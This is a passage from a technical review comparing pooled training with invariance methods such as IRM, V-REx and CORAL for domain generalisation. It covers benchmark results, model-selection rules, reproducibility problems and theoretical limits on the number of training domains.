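Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) took this approach further with *ERM++*, which keeps the pooled-training objective and improves the rest of the procedure. It starts from better pretrained weights, chooses the length of training more carefully, trains on the held-out images once the settings are fixed, and averages weights. They reported a gain of more than 5 points over standard pooled training on the same five datasets. The ERM++ loss does not use domain labels, so this gain does not depend on any of the five invariance conditions.

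### Hospital records and chest X-rays

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned whether their own datasets were realistic, since anyone who wants to classify cartoons can label some. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a better test. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, using a modified version of DomainBed.

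Their first task was to predict whether a patient in intensive care would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours. They trained on patients from the Midwest, West and Northeast of the United States and tested on patients from the South. The full dataset has 30,680 patients, of whom 11.5% died. The second task was to detect eight findings in chest X-rays, and the third was to detect pneumonia alone. For both X-ray tasks, they trained on two American collections with about 441,000 images in total and tested on PadChest, a collection of about 100,000 images from a hospital outside the United States.

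They compared eight methods, including one that aligns the gradients of the training domains. They tried ten random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole search five times. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Death in hospital | Eight X-ray findings | Pneumonia |
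|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.718 |
| Group DRO | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.725 |
| IRM | 0.870 | 0.857 | 0.711 |
| V-REx | 0.873 | 0.846 | 0.719 |
| RVP | 0.866 | 0.847 | 0.727 |
| CORAL | 0.870 | 0.855 | 0.756 |
| MLDG | 0.876 | 0.803 | 0.600 |
| Gradient alignment | 0.873 | 0.794 | 0.639 |
| Model trained on the test domain | 0.852 | 0.894 | 0.841 |

The intensive-care task turned out not to test domain generalisation, because pooled training on the other three regions did at least as well as training on patients from the South. It still showed that an unnecessary penalty can lower performance. When Zhang and colleagues varied the penalty weights, scores in the South were best with weights so small that the methods amounted to pooled training.

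The X-ray tasks did involve a loss, of 0.03 for the eight findings and 0.12 for pneumonia, but no method was consistently better than pooled training. CORAL recovered about a third of the loss on pneumonia, but its lead over pooled training was smaller than the standard deviation of pooled training's scores between repeats, which was 0.053. On the eight findings, CORAL did slightly worse than pooled training.

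Zhang and colleagues then created stronger shifts in the intensive-care data. In one experiment, they added an input that matched the patient's outcome 100%, 90% and 80% of the time in the three training regions but only 10% of the time in the test region. This input played the same role as colour in Colored MNIST. Pooled training scored 0.305, worse than guessing, and the other methods scored between 0.317 and 0.400. A model that never saw the extra input scored about 0.88. When the input matched the outcome 80%, 70% and 60% of the time in training, pooled training scored 0.694 and the best alternative scored 0.726.

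In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added noise to each patient's recorded weight, and the noise depended on whether the patient died. This relation varied in strength between the training regions and was reversed in the test region. When they made the training regions more different, the score of RVP rose from 0.418 to 0.655, and the score of pooled training rose from 0.388 to 0.556. More varied training data can therefore help even a model without an invariance penalty, and here it improved pooled training by more than the gap between the two methods.

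They also removed records so that the patient's sex became a misleading clue. In the Midwest data, for example, 80% of the remaining men and 5% of the remaining women died, while in the test region the figures were 10% and 50%. Pooled training scored 0.766 and the other methods between 0.750 and 0.782. Adding each patient's sex as an input lowered the score of pooled training to 0.652, and the other methods did about as badly. No method was both more accurate and fairer to the two sexes than pooled training.

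### Satellite images, molecules and tables

Koh and colleagues built the WILDS benchmark from real problems with natural shifts, using data such as satellite images, molecules, tumour slides and product reviews. Zhang and colleagues report that, in an early version of WILDS, neither IRM nor CORAL improved on pooled training on any of seven datasets. On Camelyon17, a tumour identification task, both were more than 10 percentage points less accurate than pooled training. That is a much larger loss than CORAL had on any DomainBed dataset, so its good average on DomainBed does not guarantee good results on other kinds of data.

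Most of these comparisons use images, where pooled training benefits from pretrained networks and altered copies of the training images. Pooled training has neither advantage on tables of numbers. In *Wild-Tab*, Kolesnikov (2023) tested pooled training and nine alternatives on three large tables. Two of them, one synthetic and one from real sensors, are used to predict how much power a cargo ship uses, and each has about 550,000 rows. The third, with 4.4 million rows, is used to predict the air temperature at a given place and time. The test data come from later dates than the training data, and also from different wind speeds or climates.

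Kolesnikov followed DomainBed's procedure of 20 random combinations of settings and three repeats, but used validation data from shifted conditions to choose the settings. The table shows the average size of the error on shifted test data for pooled training and seven of the alternatives.

| Method | Ship power, synthetic (kW) | Ship power, real (kW) | Air temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 932 | 1,576 | 1.741 |
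| Group DRO | 934 | 1,784 | 1.734 |
| IRM | 934 | 1,782 | 1.737 |
| V-REx | 1,094 | 1,628 | 1.739 |
| EQRM | 950 | 1,627 | 1.761 |
| CORAL | 916 | 1,679 | 1.741 |
| MMD | 917 | 1,579 | 1.737 |
| DANN | 1,029 | 1,714 | 1.770 |

These shifts raised the error of pooled training, which was 6.6%, 58.3% and 28.6% higher on the shifted test data than on test data from familiar conditions. No method reduced this error by a significant margin. The largest reduction on the real ship data was 45 kW, from a version of IRM that also limits how much information the features carry. But the results of pooled training had a spread of 133 kW, and on the synthetic data this version of IRM raised the error by 204 kW.

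Pretrained networks and altered images therefore cannot fully explain why pooled training performs well. Kolesnikov also tried more advanced networks for tabular data on the real ship records and found that they tended to make the errors under shift larger or less stable.

### Applications in 2026

Two papers from 2026 report clearer gains for invariance methods. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026), Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues predict the severity of a damaging vibration in oil and gas drilling, in which the drill bit repeatedly stops and then spins several times faster than the pipe at the surface. They define severity as the difference between the bit's highest and lowest speeds, divided by its average speed. Sensors at the bit are expensive, so the model predicts severity from 60 seconds of surface measurements such as torque and flow rate.

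Yahia and colleagues treated each well as a domain, training on six wells and testing on three from other drilling fields. They report that adversarial training, the approach behind DANN, improved performance by 10% over a baseline without domain generalisation, and IRM by 8%. The share of severe events detected rose from 20% with the baseline to 60%.

However, the models differed in more than their training objective. The baseline passes its features to a single output unit, while the adversarial and IRM models pass theirs through several further layers. Yahia and colleagues also tuned the number of layers and the regularisation strength on the adversarial model alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the additional layers or from settings that suited that model. There were only three test wells, two of them from the same field, so it is also unclear how well the result would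 generalise to other fields.

The second paper, *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026), concerns distillation, which trains a small language model on worked solutions from a larger one. It starts from 50,000 reasoning problems and uses a large model to rewrite each one for mathematics, medicine, law and science. The four versions have the same logical structure but different subject matter, so they provide the matched inputs that perfect matching needs.

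The method computes the gradient for each version of a problem and compares the four for every parameter. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient for a parameter and $V$ is its variance across the four subjects, the update uses

$$\bar g\, e^{-\tau V}$$

in place of $\bar g$, with $\tau = 0.5$. A parameter on which the four versions agree gets the full update, while one with $V = 2$ gets only 37% of it. The table shows accuracy on unfamiliar problems from three reasoning benchmarks.

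| Training | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1% | 61.2% | 70.3% |
| IRM | 69.1% | 64.3% | 72.7% |
| V-REx | 69.8% | 64.9% | 73.1% |
| One subject only | 65.8% | 61.9% | 70.9% |
| Four subjects, plain average of gradients | 75.1% | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| Four subjects, reduced updates | 79.4% | 74.8% | 82.1% |

IRM and V-REx beat ordinary fine-tuning on all three benchmarks, but a plain average over the four subjects, a form of pooled training, beat both by more than 5 points. Ordinary fine-tuning scored almost the same as training on one subject, so most of its deficit probably comes from less varied data.

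The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because they use the same data. Reducing the updates on which the subjects disagree added about 4 points on each benchmark, several times the variation between runs. Here an invariance method did beat pooled training, although the evidence comes from the method's own designers and mostly from one small model. The gain also depends on the matched problems, since accuracy fell by 5.8 points when Cheng and colleagues grouped unrelated problems at random.

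Matched data also make it easy to overstate accuracy. Cheng and colleagues kept all versions of a problem in the same set, either training or test. When they allowed versions of the same problem into both, accuracy on ARB rose from 79.4% to 89.2%, because the training set already contained the logic of the test problems in another subject.

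## Why the same method scores differently in different studies

Arjovsky and colleagues reported 66.9% for IRM on the test domain of Colored MNIST, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time. In DomainBed, IRM scored 10.1% on the same domain, but 65.2% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used labelled test data to choose the settings. The network, the data split, the random seed and the range of settings searched also affect scores, often by more than the difference between two methods.

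### Three rules for choosing the settings

Model selection means choosing the hyperparameters and when to stop training. Without data from the test domain, every selection rule needs an assumption about how that domain relates to the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete without a selection rule, and they compare three such rules.

*Training-domain validation* sets aside part of each training domain, pools these examples, and keeps the settings with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the test data are similar to the training data.

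In *leave-one-domain-out validation*, the developer holds out each training domain in turn, trains on the others and averages the accuracy on the held-out domains. The developer then retrains on all the training domains with the settings that gave the highest average. The method assumes that the training and test domains come from the same population of domains.

*Oracle selection* keeps the settings with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test domain. Nobody could use it for an unseen domain, but it shows what a method can do with good settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited it to one test-domain evaluation of the final model for each of 20 settings.

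The table shows accuracy on Colored MNIST under each rule. The middle columns give IRM's accuracy when colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% or 10% of the time in the test domain.

| Selection rule | IRM, 90% | IRM, 80% | IRM, 10% | IRM, average | Pooled training, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% | 34.2% |
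| Oracle | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% | 58.5% |

Training-domain validation and oracle selection used the same random search, so the settings that worked for IRM were available to both. Other settings score higher in training-domain validation because colour predicts the labels of the held-out images from the training domains better than shape does.

Leave-one-domain-out validation can instead favour settings that prevent the network from learning. Suppose the test domain is the one with 90% agreement, so the training domains have 80% and 10%. A model trained on the 80% domain follows colour and scores 10% on the other. A model trained on the 10% domain learns the opposite colour rule and scores 20% on the 80% domain. The average is 15%, whereas a network that has learned nothing scores 50%. Choosing such a setting probably explains why IRM scored 49%. With two training domains, this kind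 of validation also leaves only one to train on. The V-REx penalty, which is the variance of the risks across training domains, is then always zero, so validation cannot help a developer choose its weight.

The selection rule can change which method looks better. Averaged over all seven datasets, IRM is 1.0 points behind pooled training with training-domain validation and 0.3 points ahead with oracle selection. That lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, since pooled training is 1.8 points ahead on the other six datasets. On Terra Incognita, pooled training itself scored 47.2% with training-domain validation, 46.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 52.7% with oracle selection, a range of 6.5 points. The best and worst of the nine methods were only 3.2 points apart on that dataset with training-domain validation.

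Krueger and colleagues got 68.7% for V-REx on Colored MNIST, and they used the test set to tune settings for some of their scores on that dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used training-domain validation and got 10.2% on the same test domain. Other researchers do not describe how they chose their settings, so readers cannot rule out that they used the test domain.

RSC's published PACS score is 87.8%, but it scored 85.2% in DomainBed, and the gap is unexplained. Pooled training scored 85.5% in DomainBed, so RSC is either 2.3 points better or 0.3 points worse than pooled training, depending on which RSC score we use.

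### Does validation on whole domains lead to better settings?

Leave-one-domain-out validation resembles real use more closely than training-domain validation, because it measures accuracy on a domain left out of training. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether it also leads to better choices of settings. All the models used ordinary supervised training without an invariance penalty, and only the way of choosing settings varied. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

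The first experiment used PACS and 8,000 product reviews for books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. For each test domain, a search tried 100 settings and kept the best according to one of two scores. One was accuracy on held-out examples from the pooled training domains. The other was the midpoint between the average and lowest accuracy on whole domains that were held out. Zaveri used both scores with random search and with particle swarm optimisation, in which candidate settings move towards the best found so far, and repeated each search ten times.

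With the swarm, the score based on whole domains lowered test accuracy by 0.12 points on PACS, with a 95% interval from −1.03 to +0.83. On the reviews, it lowered accuracy by 0.34 points, with an interval from −0.65 to −0.05, and did worse in nine of the ten repeats. It also required three times as many training runs for each setting. Giving the lowest accuracy less weight raised PACS accuracy to 0.31 points above pooled validation, but this version did better in only four of the ten repeats and still lowered accuracy on the reviews by 0.41 points.

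Zaveri then used VLCS and Office-Home to design a better rule. For each of the eight test domains in these datasets, Zaveri trained models with the same 64 settings and tested all of them on that domain. The table shows how well three validation scores ranked the settings, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The last column shows how far the chosen setting fell short of the best of the 64.

| Validation score | Rank correlation, VLCS | Rank correlation, Office-Home | Average shortfall |
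|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation accuracy | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.9 points |
| Average over held-out domains | 0.67 | 0.98 | 2.1 points |
| Average minus standard deviation | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.2 points |

The best choice of settings beat the median by 2.8 to 9.5 points, depending on the test domain. Pooled validation had the smallest shortfall, even though the other two scores ranked the Office-Home settings slightly more accurately. This can happen because a score can separate good settings from bad ones but misorder the best few.

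The new rule combined two of these scores. It kept the 16 settings with the highest pooled validation accuracy, then chose the one with the highest

$$\bar A - \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e}(A_e-\bar A)^2},$$

where $A_e$ is the accuracy on held-out domain $e$, $\bar A$ is the average and $m$ is the number of training domains. A setting with accuracies of 76%, 78% and 80% scores 76.4, so it beats one with 70%, 80% and 90%, which scores 71.8. To reduce noise, Zaveri averaged the result over three training seeds.

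Zaveri fixed this rule before training any model on two more datasets, Terra Incognita and SVIRO. SVIRO contains synthetic images of the rear seats of cars, and each of its ten domains is a different car model. The table compares results under the new rule and pooled validation, averaged over five training seeds.

| Dataset | Test domains | Average change in accuracy | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
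| Terra Incognita | 4 | +0.44 points | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | 10 | −0.25 points | 3 | 7 |
| Both, with equal weight | 14 | +0.10 points | 5 | 9 |

The 95% interval for the combined change runs from −0.69 to +0.96 points. Results for single domains varied much more, from a 2.7-point gain at one camera location to a 4.3-point loss on one car. The settings chosen by the new rule had a better validation score than those chosen by pooled validation in all 14 cases, but better test accuracy in only five. Computing that score took 4,896 training runs on top of the 2,688 for pooled validation.

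The new rule did worst when it chose a setting that pooled validation ranked low. When the setting ranked 2nd to 8th in pooled validation, test accuracy rose in five cases and fell in three. When it ranked 9th to 16th, accuracy fell in all six. A shorter list might not have solved the problem. Zaveri later compared nine versions of the rule on all four image datasets, and those with shorter lists did worse on average than pooled validation. When Zaveri used three of the datasets to choose a rule and applied it to the fourth, the average loss was 0.43 points.

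Zaveri offers several explanations for the failures but does not test them separately. The training domains may differ from each other in ways that have little to do with the test domain. Each validation model trains on one fewer domain than the final model, which on PACS means two instead of three. Penalising the spread between domains can also make the score more sensitive to noise.

This is a single-author preprint, and its image models were small and trained for only 200 steps. The interval is also too wide to show that the two rules are equally good. The study did not cover penalty weights, so it doesn't show how best to tune IRM or V-REx. Still, it gives a reason not to spend extra compute on leave-one-domain-out validation merely because it looks more realistic.

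### Network size, image alterations and data

In the 2021 conference version of their study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested two of the reasons they suspected for the high scores of pooled training: the larger network and the altered images. The last column averages the five datasets shown.

| Pooled training with | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
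| ResNet-18, original images | 75.8% | 79.6% | 61.0% | 35.0% | 35.8% | 57.4% |
| ResNet-18, altered images | 75.8% | 79.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-50, original images | 78.6% | 83.2% | 67.7% | 41.5% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50, altered images | 77.5% | 85.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% |

The larger network added about 5 points on average, and the alterations added less than 1. The paper's averages are smaller, at 3.7 and 0.5 points, because they also include the two digit datasets. The effect of the alterations varied by dataset, with a gain of about 5 points on Terra Incognita and a loss of about 1 point on Office-Home. On PACS, the alterations helped ResNet-50 but not ResNet-18.

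Scores can differ even when two studies use the same type of network. With ResNet-18 on PACS, pooled training scored 81.7% in Mahajan and colleagues' experiments and 79.1% in DomainBed with altered images. That 2.6-point gap is larger than MatchDG's 1.5-point gain over pooled training with the same network. In Zaveri's study, which froze most of the layers and trained briefly, the highest average was 72.5%. The same models scored 73.5% in balanced accuracy, so the choice of measure alone changed the score by 1 point.

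The data split can also change which method scores best, as with MatchDG on the rotated digits. Many earlier studies had used the same digits in every domain, so a model could have seen a test digit at another angle during training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz avoided this by giving each domain different digits.

Published averages also need checking. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's list of earlier results, the method SCA scores 88.9%, 59.6%, 59.2% and 64.4% on the four domains of VLCS. The mean of these scores is 68.0%, but the list gives the average as 64.1%. The original average may have covered a different set of tests.

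### Random seeds and two versions of one table

Retraining a model with a different random seed can also change its score by several points. In the settings that Zaveri tested on Terra Incognita, scores on a single test domain typically had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. If the runs are independent, the difference between two methods with three runs each, averaged over the four domains, has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The longer training in DomainBed may give steadier results, but a lead of 1 point on this dataset would still be weak evidence that one method is better.

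The first DomainBed study and the 2021 version show how much results can change when the same researchers repeat the work. The 2021 version reran every experiment and added methods. All scores below use training-domain validation.

| Method and dataset | First version | 2021 version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 46.1% | −1.1 |
| Pooled training, Office-Home | 67.5% | 66.5% | −1.0 |
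| Pooled training, all seven datasets | 67.0% | 66.6% | −0.4 |
| CORAL, all seven datasets | 67.2% | 67.5% | +0.3 |
| IRM, Office-Home | 66.6% | 64.3% | −2.3 |
| Group DRO, Terra Incognita | 47.0% | 43.2% | −3.8 |
| MMD, Terra Incognita | 49.3% | 42.2% | −7.1 |
| MMD, DomainNet | 39.4% | 23.4% | −16.0 |

CORAL's lead over pooled training grew from 0.2 to 0.9 points. On Terra Incognita, MMD went from the best of nine methods to the worst of fourteen. Pooled training's own scores changed less, but by about as much as the leads that papers often report for new methods. Taking the baseline from the later table adds about a point to the same method's lead on Terra Incognita and Office-Home. In the 2021 version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method's lead over pooled training was statistically significant.

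Pooled training on the five non-digit datasets averages 63.8% in the first version, 63.3% in the 2021 version and 64.2% in the SWAD study, a spread of 0.9 points. SWAD's gain of 2.7 points over pooled training is three times that spread. Adding CORAL raises the average by a further 0.4 points, which is less than half the spread.

### Search ranges

MMD's lower score on DomainNet had a standard error of 9.5 points over three repeats, so two of the repeats must have been at least 28 points apart. One likely cause of the fall is the search range for MMD's penalty weight, which DomainBed drew from between 0.1 and 10. In the 2024 conference paper *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that the training loss would not fall with this range, so they lowered the range to between 0.01 and 1. MMD then scored 39.3% on DomainNet, the same as pooled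 training. They had also changed the pretrained network and the length of training, so the new range may not explain the whole recovery. The original range had worked in the first version of DomainBed, perhaps because the random search happened to try better weights.

A search range can also leak information about the test domain. If researchers have seen which penalty weights work on PACS and search only near those, the result depends on test data even if they choose the final model by training-domain validation. The search range is therefore worth reporting along with the model-selection rule.

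### Testing each model on several domains

Yu and colleagues proposed two changes to DomainBed's procedure. The first is to start training from random weights or from a network pretrained on images without labels, because the labelled images in ImageNet may resemble the test images. The second is to test each trained model on several unseen domains at once.

Yu and colleagues, citing the designers of the NICO++ dataset (2023), argue that DomainBed's practice of choosing separate settings for each test domain may not reflect real use, where one model has to handle many domains. NICO++ has 88,866 photographs in 60 classes, and its six public domains differ in background or conditions: autumn, rock, dim light, grass, outdoor and water.

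To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues split the six domains of NICO++ into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other. They did the same with DomainNet. They took the difference in test accuracy between oracle selection and training-domain validation as the possible benefit from test data. The table shows this benefit in percentage points when the same settings were used for one, two or three test domains.

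| Test domains | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Settings that suit one test domain often don't suit another, so using the same settings for several test domains reduces the gain from looking at the test data. With three test domains, the gain fell by 35% to 79%. Most of the usual datasets have only four domains, too few to hold out several and still train on varied data. Yu and colleagues therefore tested on pairs of domains for NICO++ and DomainNet, but on one domain at a time for PACS, VLCS and Office-Home. They dropped Terra Incognita because its results fluctuated too much.

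They reran ten methods with two networks trained without labels, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. The table shows average accuracy for seven of the methods, with ranks out of ten in brackets.

| Method | Old procedure, ResNet-50 | New procedure, ResNet-50 | New procedure, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9% (1) | 69.0% (1) | 73.8% (1) |
| CORAL | 70.9% (2) | 67.8% (3) | 71.9% (3) |
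| Fishr | 70.2% (3) | 65.4% (8) | 71.8% (6) |
| Pooled training | 69.6% (6) | 65.7% (6) | 71.8% (5) |
| RSC | 69.0% (7) | 67.9% (2) | 72.0% (2) |
| IRM | 67.5% (9) | 65.5% (7) | 71.6% (7) |
| MMD | 65.8% (10) | 65.9% (5) | 67.0% (10) |

SWAD came first every time, which strengthens the case for weight averaging. Changes in the other methods' ranks need more caution. With the vision transformer, the methods ranked 2nd to 7th are within 0.4 points of each other, so their order means little. RSC's rise on ResNet-50 is more convincing, because it beat pooled training there by 2.2 points.

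Yu and colleagues argue that the new rankings are more reliable because they agree better with rankings of networks trained from random weights. The rank correlation was 0.26 for the old procedure and about 0.6 for the two new ones. But with only ten methods, a correlation of 0.6 falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The old and new columns also differ in more than the two proposed changes. Yu and colleagues took the old scores of SWAD and Fishr from the original papers and most of the others from DomainBed's published results. They ran every method themselves for the new scores and trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet, following the SWAD study, because the training loss had not settled after 5,000. SWAD's lead over pooled training on DomainNet fell from 5.6 points in the old results to 3.6 and 2.2 in the new ones. Longer training may account for part of its original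 lead.

To save computing time, Yu and colleagues tried 10 settings for each method instead of 20 and ran the best one twice more with new seeds. This takes 12 trained models per test, compared with 60 in DomainBed. But the three final runs share one search, so their spread does not show how much the result depends on which settings the search happened to try.

### What a reproducible report should state

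To reproduce a score or compare it fairly with another, a reader needs to know:

- the selection rule, and whether the researchers used any labelled test data, including when they set the search ranges
- the range and number of settings in the search, and whether each test domain had its own settings
- the network, its starting weights, any frozen layers, the image alterations and the number of training steps
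- how the researchers split the data, and whether versions of the same image appear in more than one domain
- the measure of accuracy, with a score for every test domain as well as the average
- the number of repeats, their spread, and whether each repeat included a new search
- the version of the code, and the source of any baseline score that the researchers did not measure themselves.

A new selection rule also needs a test on datasets that played no part in its design, as Zaveri's rule had.

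## 2020 to 2026: what can be proved from a limited number of domains

When IRM only ties with pooled training on a benchmark, it may be poorly tuned, or the training domains may contain too little information to tell stable features from spurious ones, which better tuning can't fix. Since 2020, several groups have studied how much information methods like IRM need. Many of their theorems assume that the method finds the exact optimum and has unlimited data from every training domain, so any failure comes from the method or the choice of domains.

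### A model with Gaussian features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM in a model simple enough to solve. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, with fixed probabilities. Given the label, the stable features $z_c$ and the spurious features $z_e$ follow normal distributions:

$$z_c \sim N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

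The centre $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every domain, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ may take any values in a new domain. The developer sees only $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ mixes the features without losing information.

Suppose $f$ is linear, there are $d_e$ spurious features, and the developer has $E$ training domains. The main theorem has two parts:

- If $E > d_e$ and the domains are diverse enough, every linear feature map that satisfies IRM's constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features.
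- If $E \le d_e$ and no domain's centre $\mu_e$ is a weighted sum of the others, some feature map that uses spurious features also satisfies the constraint. It has a lower risk than the best predictor built on the stable features, so IRM prefers it.

### One domain too few

An example with two spurious features and two training domains shows how this happens. Suppose the label is whether a patient has a lung disease, the stable feature measures a shadow on the lung, and the spurious features measure the image's brightness and contrast. Half the patients have the disease, and every feature has variance 1. The table shows the feature averages for patients with the disease. Healthy patients have the same averages with the opposite sign.

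| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brightness | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Contrast | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Brightness + contrast | 4 | 4 | −4 |

Brightness and contrast each change between the training domains, but their sum has the same distribution within each class. The sum therefore has the same relation to the label in both domains and satisfies IRM's constraint. The best rule that uses the shadow and the sum predicts disease when

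$$\text{shadow} + 2\,(\text{brightness} + \text{contrast}) > 0.$$

IRM selects this rule because it misclassifies 0.13% of training patients, compared with 15.9% for a rule that uses only the shadow. In the test domain, it misclassifies 99.0% of patients, while the shadow rule still misclassifies 15.9%.

A third training domain with average brightness 2 and contrast 1 would solve the problem. The weighted sum $a \times \text{brightness} + b \times \text{contrast}$ would then have the same average in all three domains only if $3a+b = a+3b = 2a+b$, which requires both weights to be zero. A third domain with averages of 2 and 2 would not help, because brightness plus contrast would still average 4 in every domain.

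V-REx fails in the same way. The rule has equal risks in the two training domains, so the V-REx variance penalty is zero at any weight. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this failure for any number of domains up to $d_e$ if the spurious features have the same variance in each domain. Class-conditional matching would also keep the sum. True matched pairs could expose it, since two images of one patient would have different brightness and contrast if the noise varied from image to image.

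Even without the shadow, the sum misclassifies only 0.23% of training patients. Rosenfeld and colleagues estimate from simulations with randomly drawn centres that, when the spurious features have variance 1, a rule like this that uses only spurious features beats the stable predictor until the number of domains reaches roughly the number of spurious features minus the number of stable ones. With 10 stable and 100 spurious features, that would be about 90 domains.

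They also trained IRM on data from the model, with three stable and six spurious features. With fewer than six training domains, IRM did about as badly as pooled training when they reversed the spurious correlations. With more than six, it came close to the stable predictor, which had 71.9% accuracy. Even then, training often collapsed to the pooled solution unless they carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

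The threshold in the theorem is slightly too low if the variance of the spurious features differs between domains. The conditions used in the proof cannot all hold with exactly $d_e+1$ domains. In general the proof needs $d_e+2$, but $d_e+1$ are enough when the variances are equal. In one counterexample, a stable feature has centre 1 and variance 1 in both domains, while a single spurious feature has centre 1 and variance 1 in the first domain and centre 1.5 and variance 2 in the second. The combination $2.41\,z_c + z_e$ has the same relation to the label in both domains. It misclassifies 9.6% of examples in the first domain and 8.1% in the second, compared with 15.9% for the stable feature alone, so IRM selects it even with two domains for one spurious feature.

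### When the features are non-linear

Rosenfeld and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion for non-linear feature maps. They construct one that seems to be invariant in training but behaves like pooled training in a new domain:

1. Draw a ball around the centre of the spurious features for each label in each training domain. Make the balls large enough to contain almost all the training examples.
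2. If an input's spurious features lie inside a ball, output only the stable features.
3. If they lie outside every ball, output all the features, and let the classifier give the spurious ones the weights that pooled training would.

When the $d_e$ spurious features have variance 1, balls of radius $\sqrt{2d_e}$ leave out at most a fraction $e^{-d_e/8}$ of the training examples. With 100 spurious features, that is fewer than four in a million. The IRM penalty is of the order of this fraction squared, and the variance of the training error rates is at most a quarter of the fraction squared, so neither IRM nor V-REx penalises the feature map much. If the test domain's centre is far from all the training centres, nearly every test input falls outside the balls. The test error rate can then exceed 97% if the spurious correlations are reversed and strong enough.

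The theorem proves only that such a feature map exists. A network trained by gradient descent might not learn it, and a restriction to simpler feature maps could exclude it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* also notes that the construction relies on domains that barely overlap, which lets the feature map memorise where the training data lie. Still, a low penalty on the training domains does not by itself show that a flexible network will ignore spurious features elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the problem would disappear if the training domains covered the space of possible domains, but pooled training or group DRO could then be expected to do just as well.

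### A case where IRMv1 and IRM disagree

IRMv1, the practical penalty, can fail even when the full IRM constraint identifies the right predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows this with a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two inputs, the shape $X_1$ and the colour $X_2$, which, like the label, are either $+1$ or $-1$. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every domain. Colour disagrees with it 20% and 25% of the time in the two training domains and 90% of the time in the test domain. Unlike in the original problem, shape predicts the label better than colour in both training domains.

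Let $a$ be the prediction when shape and colour are both $+1$, and $b$ the prediction when shape is $+1$ and colour is $-1$. Reversing both inputs reverses the sign of the prediction. With squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in a domain where colour disagrees with the label a fraction $\beta$ of the time if

$$a^2(0.9-0.8\beta) + b^2(0.1+0.8\beta) = a(0.9-\beta) + b(\beta-0.1).$$

Both sides are straight lines in $\beta$, so if they are equal at two values of $\beta$, they are equal at all values. Adding more domains of this kind therefore leaves the same four solutions for $(a,b)$: (0, 0), (0.8, 0.8), (0.956, 0.294) and (0.294, 0.956). The full IRM constraint allows only the first two, where colour has no effect. The table compares the predictors each method selects, with half the mean squared error as the loss.

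| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Loss, training domain 1 | Loss, training domain 2 | Loss, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with zero penalty | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than pooled training does, and its test loss is higher. When shape is $+1$ and colour is $-1$, it predicts 0.294, but the average label is 0.385 in the first training domain and 0.5 in the second. When shape and colour agree, which is more common, it makes a smaller error in the other direction, so the two errors cancel in the average that the penalty measures.

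The damage affects how confident the predictions are, but not which label they favour. When forced to choose a label, all three predictors follow shape, so each is wrong 10% of the time in every domain. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) traces the failure to IRMv1's restriction to linear classifiers, which can only rescale all the predictions together.

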